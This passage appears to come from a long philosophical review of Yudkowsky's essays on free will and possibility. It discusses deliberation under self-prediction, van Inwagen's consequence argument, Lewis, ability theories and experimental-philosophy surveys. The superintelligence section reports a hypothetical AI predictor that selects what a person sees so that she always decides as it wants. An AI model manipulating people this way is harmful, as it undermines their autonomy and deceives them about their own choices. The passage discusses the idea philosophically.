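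Kapitan's two assumptions are very close to Yudkowsky's reachability and uncertainty. Yudkowsky adds a mechanism by proposing a forward search that would make a person treat several actions as available. Kapitan states the uncertainty condition more carefully. For example, a Mr Hawkins decides at 10:00 to take his son bowling at 3:00 and asks his secretary to remind him. At 2:44 he has forgotten and is weighing bowling against golf. In one sense he already believes that he will go bowling, yet he is plainly deliberating. Kapitan therefore requires only that deliberators *take themselves* to have no belief about what they will do.

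*On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso 2020) defends Derk Pereboom's later version, which deals with a harder case from van Inwagen. A man in a room with two doors believes that one is locked, but has no idea which. He can deliberate about which handle to try, but apparently not about which door to leave by. A determinist likewise believes that only one of her options is open and does not know which, so Pereboom has to explain why she can deliberate.

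Pereboom, roughly like Kapitan, requires the deliberator to be uncertain what she will do. He also requires her to believe that her deliberation is effective, meaning that for each option, if she judged it best, she would normally do it as a result. A determinist can believe this about both tea and coffee, but the man in the room cannot believe it about both doors. In a planner's terms, trying a handle is a primitive action, and leaving by the left-hand door is a result he does not know how to reach. *Pereboom’s Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) argues that Pereboom still cannot explain why deliberating would be irrational in one case but, in his view, fine in another.

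Caruso also argues more bluntly that he has deliberated about what to wear while believing in determinism, and that he is more certain of both facts than of any philosophical argument against them. An opponent can accept that he deliberated but deny that he did so rationally, so this argument mainly shifts the burden of proof. Caruso and Pereboom are both sceptics about basic desert, so neither treats this account of deliberation as a defence of free will.

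### Freedom from the evidence

David Velleman explains the feeling of freedom without relying on ignorance. In a passage from "Epistemic Freedom" quoted in Richard Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, he calls the future causally open if the present and the laws of nature do not necessitate one outcome, and *epistemically* open if they do not necessitate one way of describing the future correctly. The future can be epistemically open without being causally open because some descriptions are self-fulfilling.

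Alison Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates this with Tamsin, who is torn between going to bed and staying up to read. Velleman thinks that people want to know what they are doing, so if Tamsin believes that she will do one of these, the belief gives her an extra push towards doing it. He says her decision is whichever of these self-fulfilling beliefs she forms. She can form either without being wrong, even if conclusive evidence shows which one she will form. People then mistake this licence to affirm either future for a real possibility that either will happen. Jenann Ismael and James Joyce defend a variant in which believing that you have decided is deciding, much as saying "I promise" is promising.

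Fernandes objects that you are not justified in forming a belief just because it would be true once you had it. Tamsin's son Carlo will get whatever he believes Santa will bring, because his mother finds out and buys it, but he is not justified in believing out of nowhere that he will get a toy bear. Fernandes also describes Raamy, who is so stubborn that he would swim into a crocodile-filled river if he believed that he would. He knows his fear prevents him from forming this belief, so swimming does not seem open to him. Velleman's account therefore depends on an unexplained sense in which Tamsin could form either belief, which is close to what it was supposed to explain.

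Yudkowsky's planner avoids the first objection because it only has to suppose "I will take the taxi" to work out what the taxi would cost. Supposing this, unlike believing it, needs no evidence. Raamy's case is harder for the account, because it labels every primitive action as reachable and swimming forward is presumably one of Raamy's primitive actions. Yudkowsky could reply that Raamy's fear stops the search before it gets to the river, but he does not explain in the essay how a person's planning comes to leave an action out. Fernandes regards ignorance accounts, the family closest to Yudkowsky's, as the more promising alternative.

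In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) argues against the idea that deciding requires uncertainty. Suppose you are considering whether to adopt a child, and your best friend is confident that you will. You trust your friend and say, "Yes, I know I will." You still have not decided, because you have not yet come to see the reasons for adopting as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, your confidence in the prediction should grow, and you need not suspend it. For Hieronymi, *whether you will* adopt the child and *whether to* adopt the child are different questions. Evidence of what is likely bears on the first, and reasons in favour of acting bear on the second.

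She also distinguishes being certain from being beyond one's control. If a genetic condition gives you a 30% chance of a fatal illness and nothing you do can change that chance, you have nothing to decide, even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption is still up to you, because it is certain only in that you are certain how you will decide.

Hieronymi does not discuss Yudkowsky, but her example counts against his claim that you can decide only if you first do not know what you will decide. If the travel program received a reliable prediction that it would output "train" but did not use it, it would still have to compare $30, $70 and $90. A decision therefore requires a comparison that is not yet finished, which usually, but not always, means not knowing the result. With that change, the planner account survives her objection. The account of the *feeling* of freedom is less secure, since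 it is unclear whether someone who fully trusted her friend's prediction would feel less free.

Self-prediction looks worse when it goes against what you think you should do. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, has good reason to write a review but declines to take it on because he predicts that he won't write it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) asks whether people can treat their likely choices as given in this way and still acknowledge them as their own. It concludes that deliberation can make some use of such predictions. In *Decision and Prediction* (2026), the handout for her paper, Hieronymi attributes the problem to the mismatch between what the professor expects to do and what he would have himself do. She regards this mismatch as ordinary weakness of will.

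This dispute may be partly about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* argues that Joyce and his opponents agree that deliberating people have states much like beliefs about what they will do, each with a content and a degree. Joyce calls these states beliefs, while on Frank Ramsey's view they are intentions.

### Does it matter if someone else can predict you?

In Yudkowsky's account, the uncertainty belongs to the person deciding, so someone else's knowledge of the outcome should make no difference. Two LessWrong posts apply this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, from 2024, argues that an AI that simulates you perfectly still hasn't decided for you, any more than the laws of physics have. The post compares this to a compiler, which turns source code into machine code.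 However much the compiler rearranges the code, the meaning of the source code determines what the machine does.

The post then considers an AI that shows you a formal proof of what you are about to do. It answers that you can ignore the proof and do something else, in which case the situation you seemed to be in never really happens. A commenter explained the difficulty more clearly by treating a person as a function *f* from inputs to actions, where one input is the displayed proof. Nothing guarantees that *f* gives action *A* when the input is a proof that *f* gives *A*. For example, a version of the travel program could read a prediction of its route and then pick a different one. Nobody could show this program a true prediction, though anyone with the code could write one down and keep it hidden from the program. This is consistent with determinism, because the displayed prediction is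 one of the causes of what the program does.

Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligence could search for a proof that *would* lead the person to act as predicted. No such proof exists for the contrary program, but there must be many for most people, such as a proof that they will drink something today.

The best objection in the comments is that a predictor that also chooses what you see and hear could arrange things so that you always decide what it wants. You would still make every decision, but the commenter said this "does not quite get me what I want from my free will". The post's writer answered that someone manipulated that strongly is no longer there to make decisions. Another commenter asked what exactly was no longer there, and how such manipulation differed from a friend seating two single people together at a dinner party.

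The 2025 sequel, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, tries to supply the missing test. It argues that rewriting you into someone else removes your agency, but foreknowledge does not. To find out which decisions are legitimately yours, it proposes considering all the possible histories of your life, leaving out those in which something rewrites your brain, and looking at what you decide in the rest. This helps with extreme cases, but for subtler influence it needs a prior standard for what counts as rewriting. The post mostly leaves that standard to the decisions the person makes within those same histories, which looks circular. Still, the exchange separates prediction, which alone takes nothing from the person, from using the prediction to select her circumstances, which might. People often fear the two together, and philosophers have studied the second as manipulation.

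### Where the options come from

Somebody gave the travel program a complete list of actions, but the woman outside the orphanage had no such list. She might have thought of the back door, a ladder, shouting for help, or none of these. Yudkowsky says that people cannot search millions of possibilities one by one, and that they are often much cleverer than programs at choosing which ones to search. His domino example shows one way to narrow a search. He does not explain how people think of options in the first place, which is often the hard part of a real decision.

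A defender can reply that the essay was not meant to explain where the travel program's list of actions came from. One working example is enough to answer the objection that machines cannot make choices, and the program is one. It is deterministic, compares alternatives, and picks one because of the comparison, regardless of where the list came from.

The reply helps less with Yudkowsky's homework exercise, which was about *human* brains. He asserts in the essay that the brain has an instinctive planning algorithm that labels actions as reachable, but he cites no evidence for it. His account of "could" is also ambiguous about options that never come to mind. Suppose the back door was unlocked and the woman never thought of it. Her planning gave that route no label, so it would not have felt like something she could do, but she would have got in if she had wanted to use it.

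## Whether "I could if I wanted" answers the consequence argument

The woman would have got in by the back door if she had wanted to, and this can be true even if it was determined long before her birth that she would not want to. Peter van Inwagen developed the consequence argument to show that people in such cases have no choice about what they do. Yudkowsky's definition of "could" depends on the phrase "if I wanted", which philosophers had been arguing about for decades. *Possibility and Could-ness* does not mention the consequence argument, though, and neither van Inwagen nor the philosophers who answered him were writing about Yudkowsky's essays.

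### The argument line by line

The standard version comes from van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) and uses an operator, N. As Gustafsson (2017) reports in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, N(*p*) means "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". Van Inwagen gives two rules for reasoning with it:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N(*p*). The box means "it is logically necessary that", so nobody has a choice about logical truths.
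- **Beta:** from N(*p*) and N(*p* ⊃ *q*), infer N(*q*). Here *p* ⊃ *q* means only that it is not the case that *p* is true and *q* false.

Let *H* be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, *L* a statement of all the laws of nature, and *P* any truth, such as that the woman ran into the orphanage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* sets out the derivation in seven lines.

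| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((*H* & *L*) ⊃ *P*) | Determinism |
| 2 | □(*H* ⊃ (*L* ⊃ *P*)) | Line 1, by ordinary logic |
| 3 | N(*H* ⊃ (*L* ⊃ *P*)) | Line 2, by Alpha |
| 4 | N(*H*) | Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past |
| 5 | N(*L* ⊃ *P*) | Lines 3 and 4, by Beta |
| 6 | N(*L*) | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | N(*P*) | Lines 5 and 6, by Beta |

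So if determinism is true, the woman had no choice about running in, and since *P* could have been any truth, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

Beta separates the consequence argument from a well-known fallacy. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But even if it is true, it does not follow that rain tomorrow is necessary, because only the link between the two claims is necessary. Van Inwagen avoids this mistake by starting from a past and laws that nobody has a choice about. He supports Beta with examples. For instance, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes in the year 2000, and nobody has a choice about whether all life ends that year if the sun explodes, then nobody has a choice about whether all life ends that year.

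### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta fails as van Inwagen had stated it. They first derived from it the rule that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about *p* and *q* together. The proof starts from *p* ⊃ (*q* ⊃ (*p* & *q*)), which is a logical truth, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Two uses of Beta then give the conclusion.

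Suppose somebody could have tossed a fair coin but didn't. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other. Van Inwagen conceded in 2000 that Beta was invalid.

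The counterexample may be less secure than that concession suggests. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that it works only on one interpretation of "no choice about", and only for someone who rejects conditional excluded middle. According to that principle, either the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have, then someone could have done something that would have resulted in heads, and on one reading of "choice" that person had a choice about whether the coin landed heads.

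The argument is easy to repair. Van Inwagen redefined N so that it covers a truth only if nothing anyone could ever have done *might* have made it false. Sider calls such truths unalterable in his teaching handout *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument*. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so N no longer covers "it did not land heads" and the counterexample fails. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield instead kept the old N and made the rule stricter, so that N(*q*) follows from N(*p*) only when *p* logically entails *q*. Their argument has a single premise about the past and the laws, N(*H* & *L*), and reaches N(*P*) in one step. They have to assume N(*H* & *L*), because the coin example shows that it does not follow from N(*H*) and N(*L*). But few people who accept the two separate premises would reject the combined one, so compatibilists need a better answer than the coin example.

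### The conditional analysis and the man who cannot go outside

G. E. Moore in 1912 and A. J. Ayer in 1954 defended an answer that goes back to Hobbes and Hume, known as the conditional analysis. It holds that "she could have stayed outside" means "she would have stayed outside if she had chosen to". Determinism is compatible with this, because it implies that she was always going to choose as she did but leaves open what would have followed from a different choice.

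If the analysis is right, van Inwagen's premises are true and his conclusion is false. The laws and the remote past would have been the same no matter how hard anyone tried to change them, so nobody has a choice about them. But the woman would have stayed outside if she had chosen to, so she did have a choice about running in. Incompatibilists rejected the analysis, replying that they were more confident of Beta than of any compatibilist theory of ability, and that the conditional analysis had problems of its own.

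One problem is that the analysis covers what a person can do but not what she can choose. Extending it to choices, so that being able to choose otherwise means that she would have done so if she had wanted to, doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will describes a person who wants to choose to read this evening and also wants to choose to watch a film. She chooses to read. She seems to have been able to choose the film, but it is false that she would have chosen it if she had wanted to, because she did want to and didn't choose it.

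Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised a more serious objection in the 1960s. In the encyclopedia's version, Luke is agoraphobic, and his fear is so strong that he cannot choose to go outside. If he did choose to, he would go, because nothing physical stops him and he could make that choice only if his phobia had gone or weakened. The conditional analysis therefore wrongly implies that Luke can go outside.

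Incompatibilists have a simple explanation of what went wrong. They hold that Luke can go out only if he might still do so with everything up to the moment of decision, including his phobia, kept as it was. This test gives the right answer about Luke, but it also implies that in a deterministic world nobody can do anything except what they actually do. Compatibilists therefore need a sense of "can" in which Luke cannot go out but an ordinary person can, even though that person's choice is equally determined.

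### What the planner's label leaves out

Yudkowsky's account has the same structure as the conditional analysis. He tells readers to replace "I could achieve X" with the statement that they could reach X by taking some action, if they wanted. He accepts that it may be physically impossible for a person to have wanted anything else. In a comment on *Possibility and Could-ness*, he wrote more strongly that a decision is still a choice even when physics ruled out every other outcome. In his view, the person can even say "I could have chosen differently", because that is "a different sense of 'could'". In effect, he accepts van Inwagen's conclusion in one sense of "choice" and denies it in another. A later commenter, TheAncientGeek, objected that this was a matter of definition, not fact.

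Another reader, poke, compared people to planets. Someone ignorant of celestial mechanics might think that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning the mechanics, that person could still insist that Mars could be anywhere *if it wanted to*. This means only that Mars would be somewhere else if Mars were different, which in poke's view "gets you exactly nothing". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a person's wants select among her actions, while Mars has no process that compares orbits and moves it to the best one. But poke is right that saying what a person would do if she had different wants does not show that she could have had them, which matters in Luke's case.

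Suppose Luke has a neighbour, Nora, who has no fear of open spaces but always prefers to stay in with a book. Neither of them will go out today. Walking through the front door is a basic action for both, and both would be in the street if they chose to walk. The planner's label is therefore the same for both, although most people would agree that Nora can go out and Luke can't. The label also fails to distinguish two versions of Yudkowsky's man at the cliff edge, who will never step forward even though doing so is reachable. He may simply have no reason to step forward, and would climb down at once if a child were stranded on a ledge just below. Or he may be so terrified of heights that he would stay where he was even then.

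A defender could propose that Luke's fear removes the label, so that going out never enters his search. But a person can picture a feared act in detail and still be unable to choose it. Ordinary unwillingness also keeps options out of a search. Nora could slash her neighbours' tyres, but it never occurs to her. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly wrote in the comments that a person's internal algorithms might never enumerate many of the possibilities, and he suggested talking about an "internal state space" instead. That space would include the options Nora never thinks of, but also Luke's walk.

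Yudkowsky comes closest to giving a test for when someone lacks free will in *The Ultimate Source*. He grants that he would lack it if his brain were in a condition where what he felt and valued no longer determined what he did "in the usual way". But Luke's fear is an emotion, and it usually does determine what he does, so this test doesn't show that he lacks free will. Yudkowsky might mean that Luke lacks it because he stays in despite judging it best to go out. But then anyone who puts off writing a review they know they should write would also lack free will, and most of us think they could have written it.

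### Lewis on breaking the laws

The philosopher David Lewis answered van Inwagen in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), which van Inwagen later called the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism. Lewis restated the consequence argument as an attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity. Suppose that determinism is true and that a man at a meeting did not raise his hand but was able to. If he had raised it, either the laws of nature or the remote past would have been different. So he seems to have been able to change the laws or the past, which is absurd.

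Lewis replied that "able to break a law" covers two claims:

- **Weak:** the man is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would be broken.
- **Strong:** the man is able to do something such that, if he did it, his act would itself break a law or cause one to be broken.

Only the strong claim is incredible. Someone who could raise a hand faster than light would have the strong ability, because the movement itself would violate a law. But if the man had raised his hand in the normal way, then on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the past would have been the same until shortly before his decision. A tiny event would then have departed from our actual laws and led to the decision and the movement. The man would not have caused that event, because it would have come before both, so a compatibilist has to accept the weak claim but not the strong one.

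The reply also works for philosophers who hold the laws fixed when imagining a different act. They have to say that history would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang, but raising a hand would not have *caused* that difference either. Which facts to vary when imagining a different action later became a practical problem in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism concludes that Lewis defeats the attempted reduction to absurdity, but grants that the incompatibilist has a point, because it is hard to believe that people have abilities they could exercise only if the past or the laws had been different. Van Inwagen found even the weak ability incredible.

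Yudkowsky could easily adopt this reply. When he says the water would not have spilled if you had held on to the glass, he imagines a different act, keeps earlier events the same, and traces the act's effects forward. He never claims the act would have changed the past.

Lewis's reply does not help with Luke's case, however. Luke will go outside only if he chooses to, and he can do nothing to bring that choice about. Intuitively, this means he cannot go outside. But Lewis cannot use this reasoning, because the man at the meeting also cannot bring about something his act requires, namely a different past or different laws. Lewis has shown that the consequence argument does not rule out one kind of ability. He still needs to explain why the man at the meeting has the ability and Luke does not.

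Lewis seems to have kept working on what ability is. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss an outline found among his papers after his death in 2001, in which a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to doing it. He defines an obstacle as a "robust preventer" of the act. A phobia looks more like an obstacle than a liking for books does, though that distinction would depend mostly on what "robust" means.

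### Abilities as dispositions

Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara tried to explain the difference by treating abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, though it won't break if dropped. Fara ties an ability to a disposition to succeed when one tries, and something can mask that disposition without removing it, as the packing masks the glass's fragility. On this view, a person's choice not to speak French doesn't remove their ability to speak it, even if the choice was causally determined.

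In 2004 Vihvelin proposed a revised conditional analysis. Roughly, a person has the ability to do something if she has some set of intrinsic properties, *B*, such that if she chose to do it and kept *B* for long enough, her choice and *B* would together cause her to do it, with no other intrinsic property of hers needed. Intrinsic properties are those she has regardless of her surroundings. The simple analysis failed in Luke's case because it let us imagine him without his phobia. Vihvelin's looks better because a phobia is an intrinsic property, so we have to keep it. The laws of nature and the remote past are not intrinsic properties of anyone, so we may vary them.

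Randolph Clarke objected that this does not work. Luke's muscles, balance and knowledge of where the door is may be all he needs to carry out a choice to go outside. Let *B* be those properties. If he chose to go out and kept *B*, he would go, so Vihvelin's analysis still implies that he can. She does not require *B* to include whatever a person needs to *make* the choice. The objection applies equally to Yudkowsky's label, which also concerns what would happen once the planner had output an action. Vihvelin later gave up the view that free will consists only in this kind of ability.

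### Which facts to hold fixed

In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* (Knowles 2025), William Bondi Knowles points out that "can" changes its meaning with context, because asking what is possible for someone always means holding some facts fixed and letting others vary. In an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise has some features of the situation in mind, not every atom of it. Van Inwagen's argument concerns all-in possibility, which holds the entire past and all the laws of nature fixed. Many incompatibilists regard this as what is "really" possible. Knowles replies that if holding more facts fixed made a possibility more real, the most real kind would hold *all* facts fixed, including future ones, and then only what actually happens would ever be possible.

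Knowles still thinks compatibilists must give a reason for leaving facts out, and that convenience is not a good enough one. If the judge ignores most of the situation only because nobody could know it all, then freedom depends on our ignorance, a conclusion he rejects. This objection counts against the part of Yudkowsky's definition of free will that requires uncertainty about one's own decision, but not against the planner's label, since a planner needs a list of actions however much it knows.

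His own proposal is to hold fixed everything about the person's situation except her will, meaning her desires, values, aims and intentions. He calls what remains possible "gap-agential". To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, for example, we first list the flavours on sale, then use Freddy's tastes to work out which he will pick. Freddy's tastes help determine his choice from the list but don't affect what is on it. Yudkowsky's planner works in the same order, listing actions before ranking their results.

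Knowles also argues from how excuses work. Someone who had no alternative because of external circumstances can say that anybody, however virtuous, would have done the same, so the act reveals nothing bad about them. Someone who lacked only all-in alternatives can say only that "anyone exactly like me would have done the same", which sounds more like a confession. This is good reason to think that the excuse "I couldn't have done otherwise" does not refer to all-in possibility. The argument will not satisfy someone who thinks that a wicked character does not make a person deserve blame if its causes lie outside that person.

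This account resembles the conditional analysis, but the two give different answers. Suppose a hypnotist has made a man not want to go for a walk. He would still go if he wanted to, so the conditional analysis implies that he can. Knowles treats the hypnosis as an external circumstance and holds it fixed, so on his account the man can't go. Knowles extends this to phobias. A compulsive fear, he argues, is external to the will if it replaces the person's normal way of making decisions. On this view, Luke can't go out, but Nora can, because her love of reading belongs to her will.

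Yudkowsky needs this distinction, but Knowles admits that he has no new account of which desires really belong to a person. He thinks everyone needs such an account, since nobody would count a desire that came from brainwashing as the person's own. Another difficulty is that if determinism is true, the remote past settles what Freddy wants, even though it is external to him. Knowles answers that we should hold the external facts fixed only once there is a will to contrast them with, and should leave enough of the ancient past open that it doesn't settle what Freddy wants. Van Inwagen would say that this assumes what is in dispute. Knowles can reply that his reason for leaving the will open came from choices and excuses, and doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

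### Are the possibilities real?

Christian List agrees with Yudkowsky that a deterministic physical system can have several options, but he thinks the options are real. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024, revised 2025), List counts a system as having free will if it is an agent that acts on beliefs and desires, it has alternative possibilities, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

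List's case for alternative possibilities depends on levels of description. Suppose two physical states of a woman's brain, *a*₁ and *a*₂, amount to the same psychological state *A*. Physics always leads from *a*₁ to her going out and from *a*₂ to her staying in. *A* therefore has two possible successors, even though each physical state has only one. So determinism at the physical level is consistent with open alternatives at the level of the agent. List adds that the social sciences explain behaviour by supposing that people choose between options. He treats the success of these explanations as evidence that the options are real, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real.

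Yudkowsky would probably see the Mind Projection Fallacy here. The woman is in either *a*₁ or *a*₂, and she has two possible futures only under a description that omits which, just as his unseen coin has two possible faces only under a description that omits how it landed. List would answer that describing her as an agent does more than reflect a gap in our knowledge, because it explains her behaviour better than a complete description of her atoms would. His view also allows choices to be predictable. List's friends know that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and can predict that he will order something else, but in his view he could still order wine.

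List's view can distinguish Luke from Nora. It holds their psychological states fixed, so if Luke's state rules out going outside while Nora's only makes it unattractive, she has an alternative and he doesn't. This requires that Nora's psychology really leave both outcomes open. Knowles objects that if psychology turned out to be deterministic, List would have to conclude that people have no options, which would undermine the sciences he appeals to. Yet a psychologist who discovered deterministic laws of behaviour would surely still talk about the options people chose between. Knowles also doubts that only large-scale facts determine what people can do, since whether a thief can bend a piece of metal with his teeth depends on whether it has the microscopic structure of gold.

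Yudkowsky avoids this risk, since his planner has options even if every level of description is deterministic. The two also disagree about machines. List denies that a chess computer has free will, even though it compares every legal move and plays the best, because we can explain it equally well without treating it as choosing, as a device that turns each position into the next. The travel program would lack free will for the same reason, though Yudkowsky considers it a plain case of choice. List thinks that an AI system could have free will if it became too complex for anyone to explain in non-agential terms. This fits badly with his realism, because better tools for explaining the system would remove the evidence that it has options without changing the system.

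### The reply the essays need

For the consequence argument, which facts we may vary when we ask what someone could have done matters more than whether possibilities are in the mind. Yudkowsky varies the person's wants and holds her circumstances fixed. His position is close to Knowles's, but Yudkowsky gives no reason why this sense of "could" should be the one that matters for freedom. He also needs a way to tell a want from an inner obstacle.

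*The Ultimate Source* already contains the material for such a test. Yudkowsky imagines someone who ran into a burning orphanage and reflects that she would have stayed out if she had needed to run into the building next door to prevent a nuclear war. He agrees that a strong enough reason would have overridden her sympathy, but uses the point only to explain why people imagine a chooser standing above their motives. The question of whether a strong enough reason would change someone's action also separates Luke from Nora. She would put her book down if the house were on fire, while he, as the philosophers describe him, would not go out for any reason. Tiiba, a reader of *Possibility and Could-ness*, similarly suggested that when we judge other people's freedom, we ask whether reasons, threats or incentives could persuade them to act differently. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had built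 a detailed theory of responsibility on this idea ten years before the essays. They ask whether the process that produced an act would ever respond to a sufficient reason to act otherwise.

Van Inwagen could accept this as a good test for a phobia and still deny that Nora has a choice, since there was no fire that day and the past had determined that there would be none. To answer him, Yudkowsky would have to argue that what she would have done for a better reason matters more than what the actual past allowed. Knowles's point about excuses is such an argument, but neither *Possibility and Could-ness* nor *The Ultimate Source* contains one.

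## Experiments on choice, possibility and determinism

Yudkowsky's account is partly psychological. He thinks that people resist determinism because they picture physics as a rival to the self, that "I could" implicitly means "I could if I wanted", and that the brain labels actions as reachable before comparing them. His essays report no data on these claims. Researchers had run some relevant experiments by 2008 and ran many more afterwards, but they were testing the claims of academic philosophers, not Yudkowsky's.

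### Whether people see a conflict at all

One of the earliest experiments includes a case much like the rescue at the orphanage. In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) asked students in Florida who had not studied free will to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature. In 2150, 20 years before a man called Jeremy is born, the computer deduces from the state of the universe what he will do on a certain day in 2195. Its predictions are always correct, including this one. In one version Jeremy robs a bank, in another he saves a child from a burning building, and in a third he goes jogging. Each student answered one question about one version.

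| What Jeremy does | He acts of his own free will | He deserves moral blame or praise | He could have chosen not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 16 of 21 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 21 |
| Saves a child | 15 of 22 | 16 of 18 | 8 of 21 |
| Goes jogging | 15 of 19 | not asked | 6 of 14 |

So most of these students did not think that determinism took away Jeremy's freedom. A few of their written explanations resemble arguments in the essays, saying that Jeremy acts freely because he consciously decides what to do, or because the prediction is based on what he decides. In pilot studies about a man whose brain someone else had manipulated, almost everybody said that he was neither free nor responsible, so students were not simply willing to call anyone free. But the samples were small, and most students were judging a scenario they considered impossible, because they did not think such a computer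 could exist.

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got the opposite result when they asked about no specific person. Students at the University of Utah read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything, including every decision, and Universe B, where this is true of everything except human decisions. Over 90% thought our universe was more like B. One group was asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully responsible. When the murder was described much more briefly, 50% said so.

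Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion made the difference. In a follow-up they asked only about particular men, and most people said that a tax cheat in Universe A could not be fully responsible, while a clear majority said that a rapist could. Nichols and Knobe think the most likely explanation is that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but fail to apply it when a crime horrifies them. This can't explain all the earlier results, because most of the Florida students thought that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will, and jogging isn't horrifying. When Nichols and Knobe pointed out the inconsistency to 19 people and asked them to resolve it, ten sided with the abstract answer and nine with the verdict on Bill.

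Yudkowsky's homework exercise assumes that people feel a conflict between free will and determinism. Many do, but whether they feel it depends on how someone describes determinism, and the essays do not explain why. The feeling may also not come from careless thinking. In 2019 Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues published a survey of more than 5,000 people in 20 countries. Participants tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he had no alternative or was not the ultimate source of his act, but those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see determinism as a threat to free will. If the conflict were only a confusion, one would expect the reverse, although a good score on such a test doesn't mean that someone has thought much about free will.

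### Whether determinism seems to bypass the mind

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, proposed a diagnosis close to Yudkowsky's. They argued that many people who seem to be incompatibilists misunderstand determinism, taking it to mean that a person would end up doing the same thing whatever she thought, wanted or tried to do, so that her mind is "bypassed". Nahmias had already suggested, in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, that mechanistic descriptions of people worry us more than determinism does.

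Murray and Nahmias had participants read about either Universe A or a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and always turns out the same way. Participants then rated statements about whether determinism bypasses the mind, such as "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing", and statements about free will, responsibility and blame. The more they agreed that determinism bypassed the mind, the less free will and responsibility they attributed to people, with a correlation of −0.73. The answers about bypassing also statistically accounted for the difference in these judgments between the two descriptions. Murray and Nahmias concluded that people denied free will largely because they mistakenly thought determinism bypassed the mind.

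Rose and Nichols pointed out in *The Lesson of Bypassing* that the causation behind a correlation like this can run either way. Murray and Nahmias themselves later tested the reverse model, in which people first deny free will and then infer bypassing, and found that it passed the same statistical test.

Rose and Nichols tried to settle the order with 60 new participants, who answered the same questions about either Universe A or Universe B. Their algorithm used screening off to search for the causal diagram that best fitted the data. If determinism affects answers about bypassing only through answers about free will, then once we know what someone said about free will, knowing which universe they were asked about should not help predict what they said about bypassing. The data fitted that order but not the reverse.

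Denying free will leads some people to say that decisions have no effect. Rose and Nichols think this is because many people don't believe a determined creature makes decisions at all, and that those who say this mean that a determined person never makes any. In a second study, with 95 participants, 47% of those who read about a man deciding to have French fries in a deterministic universe said that people there do not make decisions. Only 12% of those who read about mental arithmetic denied that people there add numbers, and nobody denied that trees fall over.

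The causal conclusion is less secure than this second finding. Sixty people is a small sample for choosing between causal diagrams, and if the questions about free will measured people's attitudes more accurately than the questions about bypassing, free will could look like the cause when it wasn't. Rose and Nichols also allow that something they did not measure might cause both. Changing what people believe about bypassing would be a more direct test, and Murray and Nahmias had tried it by telling some participants that determinism does not bypass the mind. Those participants did attribute more free will and responsibility, but among people who had read about Universe A, the share who gave bypassing answers fell only from 66% to 49%. One would expect this many bypassing answers to remain if half of these readers could not make sense of a determined decision.

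The experiments on things other than decisions are more informative about Yudkowsky's causal diagrams. In Rose and Nichols's second study, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a cause had "no effect" in the deterministic universe. The average was 4.75 for the thoughts and wants behind a decision, 3.50 for the numbers in a sum and 2.00 for an earthquake that knocks over a tree. Joshua Knobe found that people also don't think determinism would make a computer's program irrelevant to its output, or a person's emotions irrelevant to her facial expressions.

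This evidence counts against the Determinator, Yudkowsky's image of a power that writes in each event separately, as a general account of how people picture determinism. Anyone who pictured determinism that way should think that the earthquake makes no difference to the tree. The evidence better fits his diagram with "Me" outside "Physics", though people seem to place only the deciding outside physics, not the whole person, emotions included. In a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe reports that many later experiments have replicated the bypassing result. He takes this to mean that people think nothing close to normal human agency could exist in a deterministic universe.

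Yudkowsky was right that determinism makes many people think their own minds have no effect on what they do. It remains unclear whether this is why they reject free will. If Rose and Nichols are right, correcting the diagram would not be enough, because people would still need to be convinced that a determined process can be a decision. An example like the travel program might convince them, but none of these studies tested one.

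### Readers who add chance to the story

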